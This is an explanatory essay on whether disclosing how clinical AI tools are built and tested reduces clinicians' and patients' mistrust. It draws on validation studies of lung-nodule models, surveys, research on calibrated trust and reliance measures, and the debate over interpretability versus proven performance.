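# Does showing clinicians and patients how medical AI is designed reduce their mistrust of it?

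## Mistrust of clinical AI and the ways of showing how a system was designed

Clinical AI is software built by machine learning that helps to diagnose, predict or advise in patient care. Developers give a program thousands of past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its own answers come close, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Hospitals use clinical AI to read scans, estimate which patients are likely to get worse and write up consultations. Many clinicians and patients mistrust it, and a common response is to show them how its makers built, trained and tested it.

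The case for showing people how a system was designed rests on the assumption that they mistrust what they do not understand, and much of the research makes the same assumption. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, 32 of which named users' understanding of AI as a factor in trust. Only 15 of the 40 defined trust explicitly, and no two definitions were the same. Trust is most usefully defined as a person's willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person then does, which researchers usually measure by whether they follow the system's advice. The two can differ, since a tired doctor may report little trust in a tool and still accept most of its suggestions.

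### Building a lung-nodule tool

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest CT scan, which is a stack of X-ray slices through the body. Most nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. Suppose a hospital installs a tool that estimates each nodule's cancer risk from 0% to 100% and flags those above a set threshold for further investigation. Such products are already in clinical use. *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* describes one from Optellum that sorts nodules into ten risk categories.

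Developers must first choose a target, the thing the program should predict. Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, separate three targets for lung scans: finding nodules, judging whether a nodule is malignant, and predicting future cancer from the whole scan. A doctor who thinks a program that only finds nodules is also judging malignancy will misread its marks. Mistrust is also reasonable when the target is too far removed from what patients need. In LungIMPACT, a trial of software that moved suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue, reports came back faster, but the wait for a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis did not shorten significantly.

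The next stages are the training data and their labels, the "right answers" attached to each case. A Dutch research model is a good example because its developers published how it performed on ordinary hospital patients. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, report that it learned from 16,077 nodules, 1,249 of them malignant. All came from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American trial that scanned people at high risk of lung cancer. Patients whose nodules are found by chance, on a scan for something else, may be very different from those people.

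Labels can also be wrong, even when researchers assign them carefully. When the Dutch team assembled hospital cases to test the model, it took cancer diagnoses from a national registry with 95% coverage, and a radiologist with more than 20 years' experience located each tumour. The team counted a nodule as benign if the registry held no cancer for that patient and at least two years of follow-up or a tissue diagnosis confirmed it. A cancer that the registry missed could still be labelled benign.

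Internal testing follows. The developers hold back part of their own data, run the finished model on it and count the mistakes. Three measures do most of the work:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless nodules that the tool leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged nodules that turn out to be cancers.

All three change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Instead, developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Bertolaccini and colleagues think the choice of threshold matters more than a small difference in AUC, because missing a cancer may delay its diagnosis, while a false alarm can lead to repeat scans, a biopsy or surgery.

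Internal testing uses cases from the same hospitals and scanners as the training cases, so a model can do well by picking up local quirks. Small samples make the results even less reliable. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 49 people who develop or validate such models. With fewer than 200 patients, the technical respondents mostly preferred to rotate which cases they held back and average the results. The clinical respondents most often chose a single split, which can by chance make a model look better than it is.

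External validation is a harder test, in which a model is run on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. Dinnessen and colleagues tested their model this way on 408 nodules from a Dutch university hospital, 49 of them malignant, and it performed fairly well. Its AUC was 0.89, against 0.93 in earlier work on screening patients, though the earlier work covered a wider range of nodule sizes. At a threshold of 17%, the model had a specificity of 0.92, the same as the Brock model, an established risk calculator, and a sensitivity of 0.57, against the calculator's 0.49. With only 49 cancers, the margins of error overlap, and the team was evaluating its own model.

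The model's risk scores were much too high. The researchers resampled benign nodules so that cancers made up 1.1% of the sample, the rate they estimated from the records of two Dutch hospitals. Among nodules with an average predicted risk of 25%, about 5% were cancers.

The 1.1% cancer rate also affects how likely a flagged nodule is to be cancer. Among 1,000 ordinary hospital nodules, 11 are cancers. With a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92, the tool flags about 6 of the 11 cancers and about 79 of the 989 harmless nodules, so its positive predictive value is roughly 7%. In the study's own collection, where 12% of nodules were cancers, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of nearly 50%. A radiologist who is told only the sensitivity and specificity cannot work out how likely a flagged nodule is to be cancer.

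Other tools have performed worse outside the laboratory. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite an evaluation of two commercial nodule finders on 102 routine CT scans with thick, 5 mm slices. The software found 80% to 89% of the nodules, while radiologists found 90% to 94%, and it raised more false alarms per scan (5.3 to 8.0, against 1.6 to 3.6). Many developers skip external validation, and 36.8% of the 19 clinical respondents in the Chouvarda survey never did it. Official approval does not guarantee thorough testing either. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a count of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 22 had support from a randomised trial.

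Monitoring begins once the tool is in use. Hospitals replace scanners, patient populations shift and vendors update their software, and any of these can change the tool's error rates without anyone noticing. The Dutch test scans already came from four manufacturers, and only 15% used the low-dose protocol typical of screening. Checking is also slow. If it takes two years of follow-up to confirm that a nodule was harmless, a hospital learns its false-alarm rate two years late.

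So a sceptical radiologist may be right. Most researchers would endorse the aim of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how good the system is for the task.

### How widespread the mistrust is

Doctors are less hostile to AI than the talk of mistrust suggests. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 how "the potential increased use of AI in your professional life" made them feel. Some 37% were more excited than concerned and 40% were equally both, which leaves under a quarter mainly worried. However, the question measures mood, and that mood is mostly about summaries and paperwork, since 72% of respondents used at least one AI tool but only 17% used one to help with diagnosis. Taking part was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may be over-represented.

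When the survey asked the same physicians what would matter for bringing AI tools into their practice, 88% rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. It also found that 92% wanted more training.

Doubts are stronger among some specialists. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, an international survey with about 510 respondents, found that 60% were sceptical because they feared inaccurate results, 65% because they saw too few validation studies, and 77% because earlier digital tools had disappointed them. Information about a system's design could address the concern about validation, but it is unlikely to undo distrust caused by earlier tools.

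The most direct question about patients' trust is in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025). In mid-2023, Nong and Platt asked 2,039 US adults how true it was that they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly, on a four-point scale from "not true" to "very true". One of the two lower answers was chosen by 65.8%. When asked whether the system would make sure that an AI tool did not harm them, 57.7% gave one of the two lower answers.

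Their analysis of who trusted and who did not casts some doubt on the idea that information cures mistrust. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, and people who had faced discrimination while seeking care had lower odds. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. That knowledge was measured with a single true-or-false question, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that many patients judge the institution more than the software.

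Newer polls cover disclosure. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how important it is that a provider "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare". Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 72% called it extremely or very important and that 63% wanted more say over the use of AI. Wanting disclosure is not the same as mistrusting AI, but many patients know little about its use in their care. Nearly half (46%) were unsure whether a provider had ever used it, and of the 16% who said one had, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how it was used. When the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust, they put new rules on disclosing AI use to patients last.

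Survey results also depend on the question asked. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor's use of AI. Weeks later, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that most were comfortable as long as humans kept oversight. That condition probably explains much of the gap. The trend is clearer when one pollster repeats its question. In an Ohio State University survey of 1,007 adults, 42% were open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024 (*Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises*, Becker's, 2026).

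### Forms of exposure, from a sentence to a seat at the table

Exposure to design means showing people how a system's makers built, trained and tested it. Its forms for the nodule tool are listed below, roughly from shallow to deep.

1. A sentence on how the algorithm works. A leaflet might tell patients that the program compares their scan with thousands of earlier scans whose outcome doctors already know.
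2. A model card, also called a label or "model facts": a short standard document stating a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. The Dutch model's card would list the screening-trial nodules and warn that its risk scores run too high for ordinary hospital patients. The United States had a model card rule, whose removal it finalised in October 2026.
3. A briefing on test results, where somebody presents the figures and takes questions. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, one doctor recalled hearing at a briefing that the tool's sensitivity was high, and felt reassured that a scan it reported as normal most likely was.
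4. An onboarding tutorial, in which users work through practice cases with the tool and learn where it tends to go wrong before they use it on patients.
5. AI literacy training, which teaches what AI can and cannot do and how to judge its output. A radiologist would learn why positive predictive value collapses when a disease is rare, but nothing about this particular tool.
6. A part in development, such as helping to choose the target, labelling scans or arguing over the threshold.

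These ways of showing how a system was designed are ordered by depth, and the deeper ones reach fewer people. Anyone can read a leaflet, but only a few clinicians will ever help set a threshold. Patients may not mind being left out of the deeper forms if their doctors are included. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 93.9% rated doctors' training in AI's limits and errors as at least very important to their own trust.

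None of the forms on the list shows why the tool gave a particular answer for a particular patient. That requires explaining a single output, for example with a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that most affected the score. One of the Dutch cases was an 81-year-old woman with a benign nodule that the model scored at 17%, right at the threshold. A heat map of her scan might show that the score came from the nodule's edge and not from a nearby blood vessel. It could not show that, in ordinary hospital patients, about 13 of every 14 flags at that threshold are false alarms. A model card could include that figure, but it would be the same for every patient and would not help a radiologist decide whether this woman's flag was a false alarm.

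Surveys often use "transparency" to mean both explaining a system's outputs and disclosing how it was designed. In *Implementation of AI in radiology*, 56.3% of referring physicians named transparency as key to their trust, and the category covered both explainability and disclosure of the training data. When researchers separate the two, clinicians tend to favour explanations. In the Chouvarda survey, 84% of clinical respondents counted explainable models among the things that make AI trustworthy, and 58% counted transparent and traceable data and models. Among technical respondents, the figures were 67% and 77%. Patients may also favour explanations. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023, mostly in waiting rooms and radiology departments. Of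 these patients, 70% chose an accurate AI whose decision path they could follow over a more accurate one whose path they could not.

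## When trust is deserved and how that is measured

Those patients were ready to give up some accuracy for a decision path they could follow, so the features that make people trust a system may not be the ones that make it work well. A system's trustworthiness is how well it does its task, which is established by testing, as when the Dutch team ran its nodule model on hospital patients. Trust and reliance are the user's attitude and behavior, and both can change while the system stays the same.

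### Calibrated trust

The usual account of how these fit together comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews work on why people depend on machines too much or too little. In one case, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

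Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes what they intend to do. Time, workload and confidence in their own skill then affect whether they do it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because starting it takes more effort than it saves.

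Lee and See draw calibrated trust as the diagonal of a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which is more trust than the system's capability justifies. Points below it represent distrust, which in their scheme means less trust than the system deserves, not simply low trust. If a radiologist has little trust in a poor tool, that trust is near the bottom of the diagonal and is calibrated even though it is low.

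Mistrust of that kind is correct. A radiologist who ignores the two commercial nodule finders on the thick-slice scans where they did worse than radiologists is making a sound judgement, and a tutorial that changed the radiologist's mind would probably make care worse. A better tool would help. Low trust is also a reasonable starting point for a tool that nobody has tested outside its developers' own data, until results arrive. Anyone who wants to reduce mistrust first has to show that the tool deserves more trust.

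A tool can also deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that varies with a system's functions or with circumstances. A radiologist with specific trust in the Dutch model would use its ranking of nodules, discount its inflated percentages, and become more cautious after the hospital bought a new scanner.

Trust resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A doctor who rates their trust in every AI tool three out of five, whether the tool is excellent or useless, has poor resolution. A researcher who shows people how one tool was built and then asks how much they trust it can measure whether trust rises or falls, but not whether it follows quality. Measuring that requires tools of different quality, or advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

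Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A model card for the nodule tool could cover all three, while a leaflet with one sentence on the algorithm covers only process. People also infer one from another, so someone who understands a method may conclude that it works well. But readers can't learn how many cancers the tool misses from a sentence about comparing a scan with thousands of earlier scans, even if that sentence is accurate.

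### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires usually ask people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" on a scale of 1 to 5. They are easy to administer and well suited to learning how people feel about a system. They cannot show whether the trust is deserved, because nobody knows what AUC should correspond to a score of 3.3 out of 5. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. It concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate, partly because people may give high ratings to a system that happens to agree with them.

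In a small medical study, scores and performance moved in different directions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with that estimate plus pictures of similar earlier scans as an explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations, though the second drop was small enough to be chance.

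The clinicians' trust did not rise with their accuracy. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00 once the explanations appeared, a change that could be due to chance. Agreement with a statement about being comfortable using such tools in practice fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it. The study had only ten participants, and they judged by eye, whereas sonographers normally measure the fetus. Still, a hospital that collected only the questionnaires would have missed that the clinicians' errors had shrunk by more than a third.

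Measuring reliance requires an experiment. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and some researchers deliberately include wrong advice to measure it. The underreliance rate is the share of right advice that people reject. Discrimination is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice has a discrimination of zero.

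Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Suppose a radiologist judges a nodule harmless, the tool also rates it harmless, and it turns out to be cancer. Many studies would record overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. Others keep only the cases in which the advice contradicts the person's first decision, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what can then happen. A person who began wrong either switches to the right advice or does not, and a person who began right either holds out against wrong advice or gives in. Two scores follow:

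- Relative AI reliance is the share of right corrections that people accept.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong contradictions that they resist.

Ten of the 22 reviewed experiments used the broader count and ten used the narrower one, so overreliance rates may not be comparable across studies.

Neither count works well when the answer is a number rather than a yes or no. Nicolson and colleagues used weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the model's estimate divided by the gap between that estimate and their first guess. A sonographer who first says 30 weeks, sees a model estimate of 34 and settles on 32 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The clinicians averaged 0.65, so they relied on the model a good deal, but this average doesn't measure whether they were right to. So the researchers also counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a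 model estimate that was closer to the truth than their first guess, or didn't move towards one that was further from it. By that standard the clinicians responded appropriately on 66% of images with the estimate alone and 69% with explanations, a difference no larger than chance could produce.

### One clinician, two tools

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A clinician sees 100 cases, each with a tool's advice. If the clinician accepts the advice, the final answer is the tool's. If the clinician rejects it, the clinician decides alone, is right 70% of the time, and may still reach the tool's answer. Tool A is right in 80 of the 100 cases and tool B in 55.

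At first the clinician accepts 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. With tool A, the clinician accepts 48 of the 80 right pieces of advice and answers those cases correctly. The clinician rejects the other 32 and gets 70% of those cases right alone, which adds 22.4 correct answers. Of the 20 wrong pieces of advice, the clinician accepts 6, which become mistakes, and rejects 14, answering 9.8 of those cases correctly. The total is 48 + 22.4 + 9.8 = 80.2 correct answers.

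Now the clinician learns how the tool was designed. The clinician then either accepts more advice of both kinds, taking 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, or gets better at telling right advice from wrong, taking 80% of right advice and still only 30% of wrong advice. Each sum below adds the right answers from accepted right advice, rejected right advice and rejected wrong advice, in that order.

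| | Accepts right / wrong advice | Right answers with tool A | Right answers with tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% / 30% | 48 + 22.4 + 9.8 = 80.2 | 33 + 15.4 + 22.05 = 70.5 |
| More accepting | 80% / 50% | 64 + 11.2 + 7 = 82.2 | 44 + 7.7 + 15.75 = 67.5 |
| Better discrimination | 80% / 30% | 64 + 11.2 + 9.8 = 85.0 | 44 + 7.7 + 22.05 = 73.8 |

A general rise in acceptance helps with tool A and harms with tool B. Accepting right advice raises the clinician's chance of a right answer from 70% to 100%, a gain of 0.3, while accepting wrong advice lowers it from 70% to 0, a loss of 0.7. With tool A, a more accepting clinician takes 16 extra pieces of right advice (a gain of 4.8) and 4 of wrong advice (a loss of 2.8), for a net gain of 2 right answers. With tool B, the clinician takes 11 extra pieces of right advice (a gain of 3.3) and 9 of wrong advice (a loss of 6.3), for a net loss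 of 3. The break-even point is a tool that is right 70% of the time, the same rate as the clinician alone.

A questionnaire would probably record more trust in both cases. With tool B, however, the clinician's decisions would get worse, falling to 67.5, below the 70 they would have reached with no tool. The underreliance rate would also look encouraging, since it halves from 40% to 20%. Only the overreliance rate, which rises from 30% to 50%, shows the problem. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice stays at 30 points, so the clinician has become no better at telling them apart. When the clinician does get better at this, the gap widens to 50 points and their decisions improve with either tool.

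Knowing a tool's overall accuracy is not enough either. Suppose the clinician learns that tool A is right 80% of the time and therefore accepts 80% of its advice, but at random. The total is 64 + 11.2 + 2.8 = 78.0, which is lower than at the start and lower than the 80 they would get by accepting everything. It helps most to have some idea of which 20 cases the tool gets wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as just the probability that a person follows the advice, and calculates the losses from following it too much or too little separately from the losses from failing to tell cases apart.

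An experiment on used-car prices had a result close to the "more accepting" row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. This group followed right advice more often than the others (74.7%, against 69.8%), but also followed wrong advice more often (64.2%, against 58.1%). Because three-quarters of the advice was right, the group's accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right half the time, the same shifts would have lowered accuracy slightly.

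The extra acceptance came from cars for which the two partial conclusions agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the parts agreed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that designers should encourage more acceptance only where the AI is more reliable than the person using it. Their participants were members of the public, and the display explained individual outputs, not how the system was built or tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence for that conclusion than for what would happen in a hospital.

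### Rejecting good advice

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that clinicians more often trusted AI second opinions too little than too much, although much of the worry about clinical AI concerns excessive trust. The study pooled six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI (right about 80% of the time in most of the simulations) and gave a final diagnosis. When the advice contradicted their first diagnosis, they kept their own 72% of the time.

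Participants who began with the right answer mostly kept it when given wrong advice, as they should have. But those who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice were, overall, more likely to keep their mistake than to correct it. The spinal X-ray study was an exception, and its participants usually accepted correct advice.

The "appropriate reliance" score of 28% sounds worse than it is. When the clinician and the AI are both initially right, the formula counts a success only if the clinician's confidence rises, so a doctor who was already certain lowers the score. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may also make people less willing to change it, so a tool that flags a scan before anyone has read it could produce a different pattern.

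Other work supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In the ultrasound study, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance once clinicians had the explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering general questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from it and were misled in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. Experience probably matters too. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which novices tend to overrely, because they are worse at spotting errors, while experts may underrely. An experiment on students could therefore miss the main problem among consultants.

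A less common error can be more harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concerns chatbots for community health workers and treats overreliance as the more serious error. A worker who follows a confident wrong answer may do harm, whereas one who rejects a right answer can still rely on training, supervisors and colleagues, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. This argument is sound where ordinary care is good and still in place, but weaker where ordinary care misses a lot or a hospital has reorganised its work around the tool.

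The two-tool example suggests that whether rejecting right advice or accepting wrong advice does more harm depends on the tool. At the start, a clinician using tool A loses 9.6 right answers by rejecting right advice (32 rejections at 0.3 each) and 4.2 by accepting wrong advice. With tool B, the clinician loses 6.6 by rejecting right advice and about 9.5 by accepting wrong advice. So a hospital should worry more about radiologists rejecting right advice if its nodule tool is excellent, and more about them accepting wrong advice if the tool is mediocre.

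All of these measures only allow for a clinician taking advice or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that real clinicians often do something in between. A radiologist who sees a risk score of 17% might neither accept nor dismiss the flag, but book the next scan in three months instead of twelve. Even wrong advice can lead to an extra test that helps the patient, but an experiment that recorded only the diagnosis would count that case as a failure. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep the measures but use them in more realistic tasks, such as having radiologists write their findings as free text, as they would for a real patient. Most experiments are far less realistic, and the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

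## Three views of what showing the design does

Learning how a tool was built and tested might lead clinicians to accept more of its advice, right or wrong, or might help them tell good advice from bad. Which is more likely depends partly on why people mistrust clinical AI, and researchers disagree about that. Some hold that people mistrust what they cannot understand, so showing them how a system works will reduce their mistrust. Others hold that people trust a tool because of its proven results and the people who vouch for it, and that knowing how it works adds little. Still others warn that seeing the design can raise trust in good and bad tools alike, and that some mistrust is reasonable.

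Much of this debate is about explaining single outputs or building models simple enough for a person to follow. Only some of the arguments also apply to information about a system as a whole.

### Mistrust from not understanding

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, trace people's reluctance to use medical AI to two beliefs. People see an algorithm as a "black box" whose inner workings they cannot follow. They also believe, mostly wrongly, that they understand how doctors decide.

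A patient with a suspicious mole may feel sure of what a dermatologist does when examining it, yet be able to say only that "she checks whether it looks like cancer". The dermatologist may be unable to explain her judgement either. So the patient demands an explanation of the algorithm's judgement that the doctor never has to give for her own.

If that is the problem, the remedy can be simple. Patients only need to feel that they understand the algorithm about as well as they think they understand the doctor, even if they can't follow the mathematics. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes the single diagram the three researchers used to test this. It showed how a doctor or an algorithm judges a photographed mole by its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter.

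The researchers see mistrust as a loss to patients, because medical AI is cheap, easy to scale and often better than human providers. Cadario told Science|Business that people have a right to an explanation, and that openness also helps developers "because it will drive adoption". This argument is sound for a good tool, but the same diagram could also make people more willing to use a bad one. In Harvard Business Review's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, the researchers report that consumers think AI ignores their individual needs, performs worse than a comparable human and cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. A diagram of the method doesn't address some of these worries, since it doesn't show who is responsible when the AI fails.

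Mertz and colleagues reviewed studies of what doctors want to know about medical AI. In most of them, doctors wanted to know what data the developers had used and how they had built and tested the system, rather than the technical details of the algorithm. In three, information about the system's limits was key to doctors' trust. One interview study found that both doctors and patients cared more about the data sets than the algorithms, because they wanted to judge whether the output would apply to a particular patient. For example, a radiologist who learns that a nodule model was trained on screening patients can take that into account when reading a hospital patient's scan. Two other studies, however, found that information about how the algorithm works raised doctors' trust or their intention to use the system.

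Understanding a model can also reveal that it gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes a program that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow behind them. Another model, which predicted which pneumonia patients would die, rated people with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowers their death rate. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

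Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend that kind of choice. They argue that even if clinicians' preference for systems they understand is only a prejudice, designers should take it into account, because a tool that doctors ignore helps nobody. They also think the preference can be justified, since patients' outcomes depend on how doctors respond to an output as well as on whether it is correct. A pathologist they quote wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and said "it doesn't have to be very accurate". For that job, knowing why the software marked an area may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

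The invented clinician from the two-tool example, who is right 70% of the time alone, shows how this might work. Suppose an opaque tool is right in 85 of 100 cases, but the clinician accepts only a fifth of its advice, at random. The expected total is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70 = 73 right answers. Now suppose a simpler tool is right in only 80 cases, but the clinician understands it and accepts four-fifths of its advice, again at random. The expected total is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78, so the less accurate tool leads to more right answers. However, the gain comes entirely from greater acceptance, which would lower the total if the tool were right less often than the clinician.

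### Trust from proven results

Hatherley and colleagues were replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks that requiring medical AI to be understandable is too strict and can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain after half a century of use to steady patients' moods. Patients accept this because the drugs work. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some offsetting benefit.

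Like Cadario and colleagues, London thinks doctors are black boxes too, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Cadario and colleagues want to explain algorithms a little, so that patients will treat them as they treat doctors. London would compare how often algorithms and doctors are right. Testers can measure an algorithm's errors far more easily than a consultant's, because they can run it on thousands of cases.

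Medicine has also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations over results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to protect health. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, and the researchers stopped the trial early because this group had more lung cancers and more deaths than the control group.

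London also reads the pneumonia case differently. In London's view, the model correctly predicted who dies under ordinary care, which was what its data could support, and it would have been dangerous only if doctors had used it to decide who needed intensive care. London thinks the way to protect patients is to match each tool to a decision its data can support, test it on that decision, and restrict it to that use, much as a drug has approved uses.

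Although this is an argument against demanding explanations, it depends on people seeing how the model was designed. Nobody can restrict a model to its proper use without knowing what it predicts, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests, all of which a model card contains. London would require evidence of how well the algorithm works and for whom, but not an account of how it works.

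Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a similar position in a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. A heat map shows which part of a scan influenced a model, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the map highlights a patch of lung containing a nodule, the radiologist may assume that the model responded to the nodule, when it could have responded to a blood vessel in the same patch. The radiologist assumes whatever explanation seems medically sensible, which tends to make the model look better than it is. Ghassemi and colleagues think such explanations can help developers find faults but cannot justify relying on any single answer from the model. To justify that reliance, they want thorough testing in many different populations.

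*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that explanations can lead a doctor to accept a poor prediction because the reasons look familiar, or to dismiss a good one because the reasons clash with clinical knowledge. It proposes basing trust instead on validation and on impact studies, which test whether a model helps doctors and patients make decisions. The European Society for Organ Transplantation made a similar argument in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), under the heading "Performance, Not Promise". The society wants results for each tool's intended task, including for patient groups that training data often underrepresent.

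These arguments are about what trust should rest on, but a related claim is that it already rests mainly on experience and on other people. Sagona, Dai and colleagues, in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism is still unclear. People trust the drug after decades of use, backed by trials and regulators, and AI can likewise earn trust through a record of "getting it right". Patients do not understand MRI scanners either, but they trust the doctor who reads the scan. With AI, too, they argue, what matters is whether the doctor can interpret and communicate the findings.

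Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, found a similar view among 20 people, mostly geneticists and data scientists, who work on software that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces. The interviewees thought users would trust such a tool if those users could vouch for its accuracy and trusted the people who built or used it. Trust of this kind is often indirect, just as trusting a bridge to bear your weight means trusting its engineers.

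*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* puts human oversight first for patients, and reports that people prefer human judgement even when they accept that the AI is better at diagnosis. If that is right, few patients are asking for the information in a leaflet about the algorithm. The American survey also suggests this, because trust in the health system predicted trust in its AI, and knowledge of AI did not.

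The comparison with drugs has limits, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a nodule model's error rates can shift. Sagona and colleagues themselves note that AI differs from an X-ray machine because its data and its developers' assumptions can introduce bias that doctors find hard to detect. There is also far more evidence for aspirin than for most clinical AI, since few authorised devices are supported by a randomised trial. London asks for trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and for continued checks once a tool is in use. By that standard, doctors would have good reason to mistrust many of the tools hospitals can now buy.

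### When mistrust is reasonable

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Hallowell and colleagues quote, says everyone aims "to trust the trustworthy, but not the untrustworthy". By that standard, an intervention that raises trust succeeds only if the trust is deserved.

Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish eight combinations, based on whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the person's reasons are good. Only two are sound: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. A patient who trusts an excellent tool because it is convenient will come to no harm this time, but the habit carries over to the next tool, which may be dangerous.

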